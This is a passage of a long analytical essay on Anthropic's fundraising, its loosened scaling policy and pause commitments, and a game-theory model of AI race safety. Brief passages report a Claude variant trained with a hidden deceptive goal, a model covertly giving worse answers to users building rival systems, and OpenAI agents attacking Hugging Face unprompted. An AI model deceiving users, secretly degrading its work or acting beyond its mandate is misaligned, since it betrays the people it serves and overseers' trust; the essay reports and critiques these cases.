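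"Core views" also contains Anthropic's fullest early argument for building frontier models. The company expected some of the worst dangers to appear only in systems close to human level. It also argued that some safety methods, such as constitutional AI and debate (in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge), work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, it added, proving this would require large models.

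Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model was not enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and look inside it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an example in July 2023. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was working on a version of Claude with an ordinary public goal and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception, an experiment that an ordinary customer of a chatbot company could not run.

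The safety argument supports staying close to the frontier, but not the fundraising deck's claim that the leaders of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead" to catch. A model a few months behind the leader is nearly as useful for research, so a lab can study frontier models without having the best one. In "Core views" Anthropic objected only to careful researchers being "far behind the frontier". It also planned to do some of its riskiest work, deliberately training models to deceive or scheme, on small models that could do little harm.

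Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called its task a balancing act. It did not say how far ahead or behind it should be. Andy Matuschak, who researches software for learning, complained in his online notes that Anthropic had not discussed incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic needed to explain why it would resist. He also wanted to know how its actions would affect other labs. His first objection looks stronger given the deck, because Anthropic was about to take on investors who would profit from the acceleration it said it did not want.

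### The dispute after Claude 3

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, and the largest ranked first on Epoch AI's index. Some people who had followed the company were surprised, because they believed it had promised to stay behind the leaders.

In "Core views" Anthropic said it did not want to speed up AI progress and described how it had handled one model. The written record contains no promise about later models.

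The other evidence is second-hand. Critics have said in online discussions that Amodei told Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic's first round, that the company was committed to avoiding any meaningful lead. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a broader charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and then released frontier models without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

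These recollections are consistent with each other and with the decision to hold Claude back in 2022. But an impression is weaker than a promise, and a listener may remember a founder's description of his current plan as a commitment. The versions also differ in what they allow. A company that only has to avoid a meaningful lead can still release the best model by a small margin, which a rule of releasing only second-best models would forbid. Claude 3 clearly broke the stricter rule but perhaps not the looser one.

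Some critics go further and argue that if Amodei told early supporters that Anthropic would avoid taking a lead, and told investors that it might soon be impossible to catch, he lied to one of the two groups. The statements would not conflict if the deck meant that only newcomers would be unable to catch up. Defenders add that Anthropic could train the best model without releasing it. Critics doubt that investors would have backed a company that planned to hold back its best model, but defenders point out that OpenAI raised billions while telling investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

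Anthropic could also have changed its mind between the private conversations and the deck. That would clear it of lying, but it would still have owed an explanation to anyone who had invested or taken a job because of the earlier plan.

Two months after the release of Claude 3, TIME interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees and reported that they saw no contradiction in being known as the most cautious company while selling one of the most advanced models. Amodei said that which dangers AI systems will pose was "an empirical question", and that answering it required building and studying powerful systems. That explains why Anthropic built Claude 3, but it doesn't show what he had told people in private, so the charge that he misled early supporters is plausible but unproven.

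### "Race to the top"

Amodei's main answer to the problem of racing is that a company can also make its rivals safer, which he calls a "race to the top". TIME illustrated this with the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped the policy would pressure competitors to do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

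Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denied that the phrase meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", though it can sound that way. He described it as working through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

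In the same essay he admitted a "real tension". A leading company can do more to pull the others up, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still pull others up to some extent.

Zvi Mowshowitz responded to that footnote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade if the best safety practices are still inadequate, especially since Anthropic could encourage them from second place.

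The copied policies are evidence for Amodei's theory, but they show only that rivals will adopt similar documents. It is harder to tell whether rivals would match an expensive sacrifice, and until late 2026 Anthropic had made few for them to match.

### Money from the Gulf

Amodei was more direct with his staff about needing money to stay at the frontier. In July 2025, WIRED reported on a leaked memo in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He argued that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without the region's capital. He was unhappy with the decision because the investments would probably enrich authoritarian rulers.

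This adds a step that Anthropic had left out of "Core views". The full argument is that safety research needs frontier models, frontier models need enormous sums of money, and so a safety-focused lab should accept investors it would rather avoid. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the argument sets no limit on fundraising, because the amount Anthropic must raise depends on how much its rivals spend.

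The memo is also in tension with Amodei's essay of that January, which argued for keeping powerful AI from authoritarian governments. Shares in Anthropic would give Gulf rulers profits but not chips or models, so the two positions are compatible, but only barely.

### How the promise to pause disappeared

In "Core views" Anthropic had said it would soon make commitments outsiders could check, and would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It kept that promise in September 2023 with the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels.

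According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay about Anthropic's coming listing, Anthropic wrote in its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outran its safeguards. The company also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. A longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, but this description left out the company's right to revise its commitments.

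Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organization that grades AI developers on risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. A year later, SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7.

In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without keeping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but not in the main summary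 of revisions, where readers would be more likely to look.

Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the commitment with a roadmap of safety goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

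Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is that if one careful company stops, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and considered an honest statement of limits better than a commitment nobody would honour. But it also warned that other companies had modelled their policies on the RSP and might now weaken theirs too.

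Kaplan's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but a lab that will slow down only when it is ahead has a safety reason to get ahead, and its effort to do so gives rivals a reason to hurry. That condition is also hard to meet. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led on some broad test, and none was clearly in front. If all three adopted the same rule, none would have to pause.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that Anthropic made every revision at a higher valuation, from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. This is weak evidence that investors caused the changes, because any revision in that period would have coincided with a higher valuation. The essay's better argument uses an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Someone who buys shares at that price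 is paying for years of fast growth, which a long pause would put at risk.

### Two statements in the same week of June

Anthropic submitted its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. Three days later, in *When AI builds itself*, it recommended that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It was asking governments to make possible a pause that could stop the growth it wanted investors to value.

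*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* nevertheless rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic had recently accepted losses to uphold a different principle. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million Pentagon contract and told a court that the dispute had put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. This shows that the company would accept a serious loss over how a customer used its models, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company would delay building the next one, a decision outsiders can hardly see.

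Anthropic also took a step that month to hold back its competitors. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed in a 319-page document that the model would give deliberately worse answers, without notifying the user, if the user appeared to be developing a rival frontier system with it. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called this "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place.

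In the earlier two-lab example, a follower that could rent the leader's AI cut its lag in half. Anthropic's restriction takes away some of that help. A company might do this to slow dangerous research elsewhere or to protect its lead, and either motive would produce the same policy.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, between the confidential draft and the public prospectus, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the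 internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, giving outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's to check its safety practices during and after training. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might be an obstacle. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify one.

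The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together" on standards while legislation catches up. He also wanted tighter limits on China's access to chips, to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

Amodei wrote that earlier proposals to pause, such as a 2023 open letter, made little sense because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

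That is a fair point about 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with "Core views", in which Anthropic argued that year that safety researchers urgently needed the largest models in existence. If those models were comparable to bacteria, the need was less urgent than it seemed. The same reasoning could also justify delay indefinitely, since each generation of models looks primitive once the next one exists. Amodei avoided that problem by saying that current models had finally become an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

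A coordinated slowdown would also suit a company near the front of the race. Amodei said it would let developers do the necessary work without giving up their commercial advantage. If every lab slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead and can raise money without having to promise investors that they will race faster.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found readings of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy before the listing to a proposal that fell far short. The marketing theory is not very convincing on its own, because warning that your product may soon take over the internet is an unusual way to sell shares. But the proposal required little of Anthropic as long as its main parts depended on other people. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks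 as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

### Six per cent of research compute

Five days after the essay, Anthropic released figures on how it divides its compute, which allow a rough check on its priorities. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work.

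News outlets disagreed about what a second figure, 12%, measured. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Ghaffary reported the same. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dated the sample week to 13–20 July, reported that AI-run research used 12% of all research compute. The first reading is more likely, since three outlets reported it and only one reported the other.

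Anthropic called its estimate conservative because it classified work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today added that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Both points are reasonable. One large training run can use more chips than a whole team of interpretability researchers.

Still, at 6%, Anthropic spent about $16 on compute for other research for every dollar it spent on compute for safety. The absolute sum for safety was probably large. If research took half of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and the July week was typical, Anthropic spent about $270 million on safety compute in those six months, more than twice its entire Series A.

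The figure also weakens the simplest argument for raising money as a safety lab. In 2022 Anthropic described its compute budget as a tool for safety research. By 2026 most of its research compute went to making models more capable, and safety research received a small share of a very large total. Anthropic said it would expect this split to change if the industry coordinated on pacing, which implies that competition was affecting it.

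### The listing-day pledge and the delay that followed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Moran reported that, before the opening bell, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to improve the whole industry whether it was ahead or behind.

In a message released after the debut, he made a firmer promise that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. Hindustan Times also quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". He said the money strengthened this resolve by improving the company's finances, whereas the usual worry is that going public weakens it. He is partly right, because a company with well over $100 billion in cash can survive a delay that would ruin a smaller one, though its new shareholders will want growth.

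The first evidence came eleven days later, when WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, said that Anthropic would postpone pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

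UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' abilities to security, monitoring and other safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. It also reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on making models more capable.

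Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's index supports this, since the typical leading model had stayed in first place for only about seven weeks. METR had measured progress at twice the previous year's pace, so losing six weeks meant losing about as much progress as three months would have brought the year before.

The real loss is smaller. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic was also short of compute and had been buying extra capacity at high prices, so it could presumably use some of the idle chips to serve customers. The 14-day waiting period Anthropic adopted for itself is also modest compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

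The shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, but the rise makes it hard to argue that investors punished Anthropic for waiting six weeks.

### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic has given different answers to this question, depending on the date and on whom it was addressing.

| Date | Document | Main audience | Position on slowing down alone | Source |
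|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First RSP | Public and policymakers | Would pause if safeguards fell behind, but could revise this if rivals did not match it | *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* |
| February 2026 | RSP version 3.0 | Public and policymakers | Would not pause without a significant lead | Semafor |
| 12 September 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Industry and governments | Would admit evaluators alone; limits on progress needed coordination | Amodei |
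| 26 October 2026 | Prospectus | Investors | Would not pace the frontier on its own | Mowshowitz |
| 19 November 2026 | Listing-day message | Shareholders and public | Would take as long as necessary, with no condition about rivals | Hindustan Times |
| 30 November 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" | Public and lawmakers | Delayed one training run; would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely | Amodei, WPXI |

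The prospectus entry is Mowshowitz's summary, not Anthropic's wording. He concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators but that it thought the rest of the plan was no good unless the whole industry joined.

Most of these positions are compatible if "pacing" has two meanings. A company can take extra time over a model that has not passed its tests, or it can slow its general rate of progress even when every model has passed. The listing-day pledge is mostly about the first, and the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, is about the second. In September, Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, without halting training.

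The documents still conflict in one case. Suppose Anthropic cannot make its next model safe enough, and rivals that are level with it are about to train similar models. Anthropic has no obligation to pause under the RSP as Semafor described it, because it has no significant lead, but it must wait under the listing-day pledge. The pledge is newer and stronger, but it is a sentence in a message from the chief executive, and Anthropic has already been willing to rewrite even the RSP, its formal policy.

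The November delay is better evidence than either text, because Anthropic acted without waiting for OpenAI or Google. An investor who relied on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus five weeks earlier would not have expected Anthropic to go that far. The training run was due to start in the same month as the listing, so people who bought the shares had good reason to ask when Anthropic decided to postpone the run.

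But a planned six-week delay is a fairly easy test for a company that had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reported in June that a prediction market gave only about a 2% chance that Anthropic would ever pause under its RSP. Given the delay, that figure looks too low as an estimate of the chance that the company would slow down at all. The delay is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if waiting meant falling a year behind.

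Amodei wrote in the November essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In 2023 the company had put the burden of proof on showing that safety was solvable, writing in "Core views" that it should always act as though safety might prove unsolvable unless it had enough evidence to the contrary.

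Mowshowitz asked why Amodei was confident that he would recognize the moment to stop. He had good reason to ask, since Anthropic admitted to investors that it had once missed a significant acceleration in its own development. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so ordinary shareholders cannot force the company to hurry or to wait. The embedded evaluators could at least tell the public whether Anthropic was following its own rules. Amodei says they have started work, but Mowshowitz says they do not yet have the full employee-like access that Amodei promised, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets.

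## Whether such pitches speed up the race

When Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, he was glad to see a lab focused on safety but worried that another competitor might speed up the whole field. "This is proliferation," he recalled thinking, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

A fundraising pitch could speed up AI development in four ways. It could attract money that would otherwise have been spent outside AI. Rivals could hear about the pitch and work faster. The lab could use the money to sign contracts that it can pay for only by selling better models. And a lab known for caution could make racing respectable to people who would otherwise have stayed out. Each effect depends on what would have happened without the pitch, which nobody can observe.

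### New money or the same money

Tallinn invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". On the podcast Manifold he said that investing also gave him a voice in the companies, and that he remained a small investor to try to avoid accelerating them.

A careful investor displaces careless ones only if the lab wants a fixed amount of money. If a lab needs $100 million and a careful investor provides $20 million, careless investors can provide only $80 million. But if the lab accepts all the money it is offered, the careful investor's $20 million adds to the total. Anthropic's Series C raised 50% more than the target in its pitch deck, which looks more like the second case.

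Leading a $124 million round is also hard to reconcile with remaining a small investor. A lead investor may provide only a minority of the money, but usually sets the terms and makes it easier for others to join. Tallinn did use his position to influence the company. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he trusted to represent his worries about AI.

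By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such models. He wanted governments to cap the compute used in training. His change of mind deserves some weight because he knew the labs well, but he was judging the pace of the whole field and couldn't measure the effect of his own money.

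The early money probably made the most difference. Clifford, who writes the newsletter *Thoughts in Between*, observed in 2021 that it had almost become conventional wisdom that start-ups could not compete directly with DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's Series A was evidence that they could. Without that money there would have been one fewer lab, but progress would not necessarily have been slower, because the founders might have stayed at OpenAI and helped it move faster.

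Google and Amazon provided most of the money that followed. Google promised $2 billion in autumn 2023 and paid $500 million of it at first, according to The Blaze. That $2 billion, Google's earlier $300 million and Amazon's first commitment of up to $4 billion account for up to $6.3 billion of the $7.3 billion that Amodei had raised by February 2024, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024).

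Google and Amazon would surely have spent heavily on AI anyway, since Google owned DeepMind and Amazon needed strong models to offer its cloud customers. Salesforce's plans are clearer. It had set up a $250 million fund for generative AI and named Anthropic as one of the fund's first four investments (AIwire, 2023). If Anthropic had not asked, its share would have gone to other AI companies.

Even so, the investments changed who could compete. Money that Google and Amazon might have spent on their own models helped a small start-up become a serious rival to OpenAI and Google. Total spending on AI could have stayed the same while the number of leading labs went up.

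By the 2026 listing, a single investor's decision hardly mattered, because anyone who refused to buy on principle would have left more shares for the others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal report, said that BlackRock received about half of the roughly $10 billion of shares it had requested, and that the banks turned some investors away.

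Some of the money probably came from other AI investments. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter invested early in Anthropic, recommended the listing as a way to invest in AI applications and said his firm had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure, according to WGCU. OpenAI raised only half of the $30 billion it had wanted that autumn, which would also fit with investors dividing a limited AI budget. However, Business Today suggested that the listing could direct capital to AI start-ups and encourage more of them to go public. It is too early to say which effect was larger.

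### How rivals responded

Neither OpenAI, Google nor any other rival lab is known to have reacted publicly to the leaked deck. They may have discussed it privately, but they had little reason to change their plans. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and, according to Vox, had raised over $11 billion by September 2023, more than twice what Anthropic was seeking. Its managers had also worked with Anthropic's founders for years, so they would have known that their former colleagues believed in scaling before TechCrunch reported on the deck. The race would probably have gone much the same way in 2023 if the deck had never leaked.

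OpenAI reacted to Anthropic's later financial claims in a staff memo. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, wrote that Anthropic used accounting that "makes revenue look bigger than it is", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. The memo also criticized Anthropic for failing to buy enough compute and described OpenAI's own expansion as "materially ahead and widening", according to the newsletter Universe of AI, which was relaying CNBC.

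So rivals watch each other's revenue and compute, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's claims of success by claiming a growing lead. But the memo was meant to motivate staff and doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model sooner or tested it less.

The listing may have had more effect than the deck. The Wall Street Journal's reporters thought its success put pressure on OpenAI to go public quickly. Yet OpenAI had recently put off its own listing and held back a new model that did poorly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. OpenAI did this while investors were already reading Anthropic's draft prospectus, so a rival's fundraising evidently does not always make a lab hurry.

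### A model of safety in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory in *Racing to the Precipice* to study how competition affects safety. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

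Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

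s = µ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. Teams take fewer precautions if there are more of them, if they dislike each other more, or if capability matters less compared with cutting corners.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it stays behind, it expects s × (1 − e) from the leader's project. It has no reason to overtake if the second value is at least as large as the first, so the highest safety the leader can afford is

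s = Δ / e

again with a maximum of 1. The leader spends its whole lead on safety. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to invented cases. The percentages are useful only for comparing the cases.

| Teams, µ and e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
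|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% chance of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| 3 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 67% | 81% | 75% |

In one model of an AI race, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' all choose the same moderate level of safety. When each team knows its own capability, the weak ones take more risks to compensate. When they also know each other's, a leader with a close rival has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead, and close races are common. Armstrong and colleagues, who built the model, call this an information hazard, meaning the teams would be better off not knowing.

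The last row of the table is an exception, because when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Adding a third team raises the risk in the first two rows, which supports Tallinn's worry about proliferation. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

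### Applying the model to the leaked deck

The deck contained some information about Anthropic's position, including its planned compute and budget. In the model, such a leak raises the risk on average but not in every case. With three teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the teams choose a safety level of 0.67 if they know nothing. If they know everything, the leader can choose a higher level and still win whenever its lead exceeds 0.67, which happens about 30% of the time.

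OpenAI may have been in that position in April 2023, since Claude-Next as reported would probably have used less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI's managers had some reason to relax if they believed the compute figure, but reason to worry if they believed the reporters' phrase "ten times more capable".

The deck's prediction that nobody could catch the makers of the best 2025/26 models is a different kind of information because it concerns the prize. If the leaders can't be caught, second place is worth very little, and a company that believes this will act as if e were close to 1. In the table, raising e from 0.5 to 1 for three teams with µ = 2 adds more than 20 percentage points to the risk in every column. For teams that already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' adds only 3 points at e = 1. If the model is a fair guide, the prediction was the most dangerous part of the deck,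 and any lab could have made it.

Several assumptions in the model fit the AI industry badly:

- The race happens once and has one winner. In reality, labs release new models every few months, and three companies shared first place in late 2026.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a lab in third place could have a similar accident.
- Every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Google owns part of Anthropic, and AI Directory relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, was an early investor too. He and Google would both profit from Anthropic's success.
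- Capability is a matter of luck. The whole purpose of a pitch deck is to buy more of it.
- The information is true. Anthropic was trying to impress investors, and rivals knew that.
- Precautions always slow a team down. Some of them also make a product more reliable and easier to sell.

Another difficulty, according to an essay in TIME, is that rushing can be the losing move in AI. One side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but in AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Armstrong and colleagues partly allow for this by giving every team a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster. The teams in their model still take the risk, because each gains from winning and bears only part of the added danger.

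Secrecy is not a simple remedy either, because a lab that can't see its rivals' progress may overestimate it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be more dangerous than the open race. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement requires.

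Labs may know more about each other's capabilities than about each other's safety. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, Altman doubted that either OpenAI or Anthropic fully understood the other's safety practices, and warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. A leaked deck adds to what rivals know about a lab's capabilities. Outside evaluators could give them more information about its safety, which would help them check that it was keeping an agreement.

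### The language of racing

Talk of a race can have effects even when nobody learns anything new about capabilities. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI as a race separately from those of an actual race. The dangers they discussed include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the language partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. They also looked for ways to talk about AI that would encourage cooperation.

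The deck's prediction is a clear example of race language because it makes being early sound like the only way to succeed. But Anthropic wrote it for a few investors, and one sentence in a leaked document was a small part of what politicians and engineers heard about AI that year.

The public campaign about China has probably mattered much more. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used this idea to argue against safety regulation. Amodei also relied on competition with China in his essay on export controls, but he was arguing for a government restriction. Anthropic cannot easily control which conclusion politicians draw from the same premise.

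### Contracts that make delay expensive

Anthropic used the 2023 deck to offer shares, so the deck did not leave it with debts that it had to repay by building new models. It took on obligations later, when it had raised enough for suppliers to trust it with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports, citing the draft prospectus, that Anthropic must pay even if it abandons a lease. Payments due in the year starting in October 2026 average about $8 billion every six weeks, and Anthropic would still owe that money if it delayed a model by six weeks.

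Using the idle chips to serve customers helps only while customers keep paying for existing models, which competitors quickly undercut. A lab with large fixed costs can afford to pause for some weeks, but after a year its revenue might be falling while its fixed costs remain.

Without the fundraising, Anthropic could not have signed such contracts. Amazon and Google would have used many of the same chips themselves or rented them to someone else, so total compute would have fallen by less than the size of the contracts suggests. Some data centres, however, probably exist only because their builders had Anthropic as a tenant. Such contracts are the best-documented way in which raising money creates pressure to keep going, though that pressure depends less on what Anthropic told investors than on how much compute it chose to order.

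### Making the race respectable

People who fear AI might be more willing to build or fund it at a company that shares their fear. The researcher Jacob Coxon worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Fortune (2026) reported. He had come to believe that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race" anyway.

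His account is evidence that people can believe the warnings and continue the work. It doesn't show that they would have stayed out of AI if Anthropic had not existed, and Coxon had come from OpenAI. According to a second report by Fortune (2026), Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Warnings may also help attract money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* criticized companies that warn of catastrophe while speeding up deployment. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25% by the time he had raised $7.3 billion, so the warning evidently did not deter investors. It is much harder to tell whether it attracted them, because Anthropic also had a good model and a famous team.

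No founder of a later lab is known to have credited Anthropic with making the race acceptable. DeepMind and OpenAI had set the example earlier, and Tallinn had backed DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Despite Anthropic's reputation, other people worried about AI criticized it. In the week of the listing, safety advocates published an open letter condemning its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", and Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters.

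### Testing the defence

A defender of the pitch can grant that some acceleration happened and still argue that it was worth it. The argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-focused labs help to build it.
2. Safety research needs frontier models.
3. Frontier models need a great deal of capital.
4. Investors provide that capital only if they expect a return, so a lab must give them a forecast.
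5. A careful lab at the front can slow down when necessary, or shape the rules for everyone.

Dubach thinks the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is "doing fine", and the progress of xAI and DeepSeek supports him. But critics of acceleration are mainly concerned about when it arrives. In 2023 Anthropic thought AI might begin to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution within about a decade. On that timeline, if AI arrived a year earlier, there would be about a tenth less time to prepare.

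"Anyone can build it if they have enough money," Amodei told TIME. If money is the main obstacle, raising billions of dollars helps to remove it. The argument that such pitches don't speed up the race therefore depends on other labs having plenty of money regardless. That was probably true by 2023, but it is less clear for 2021.

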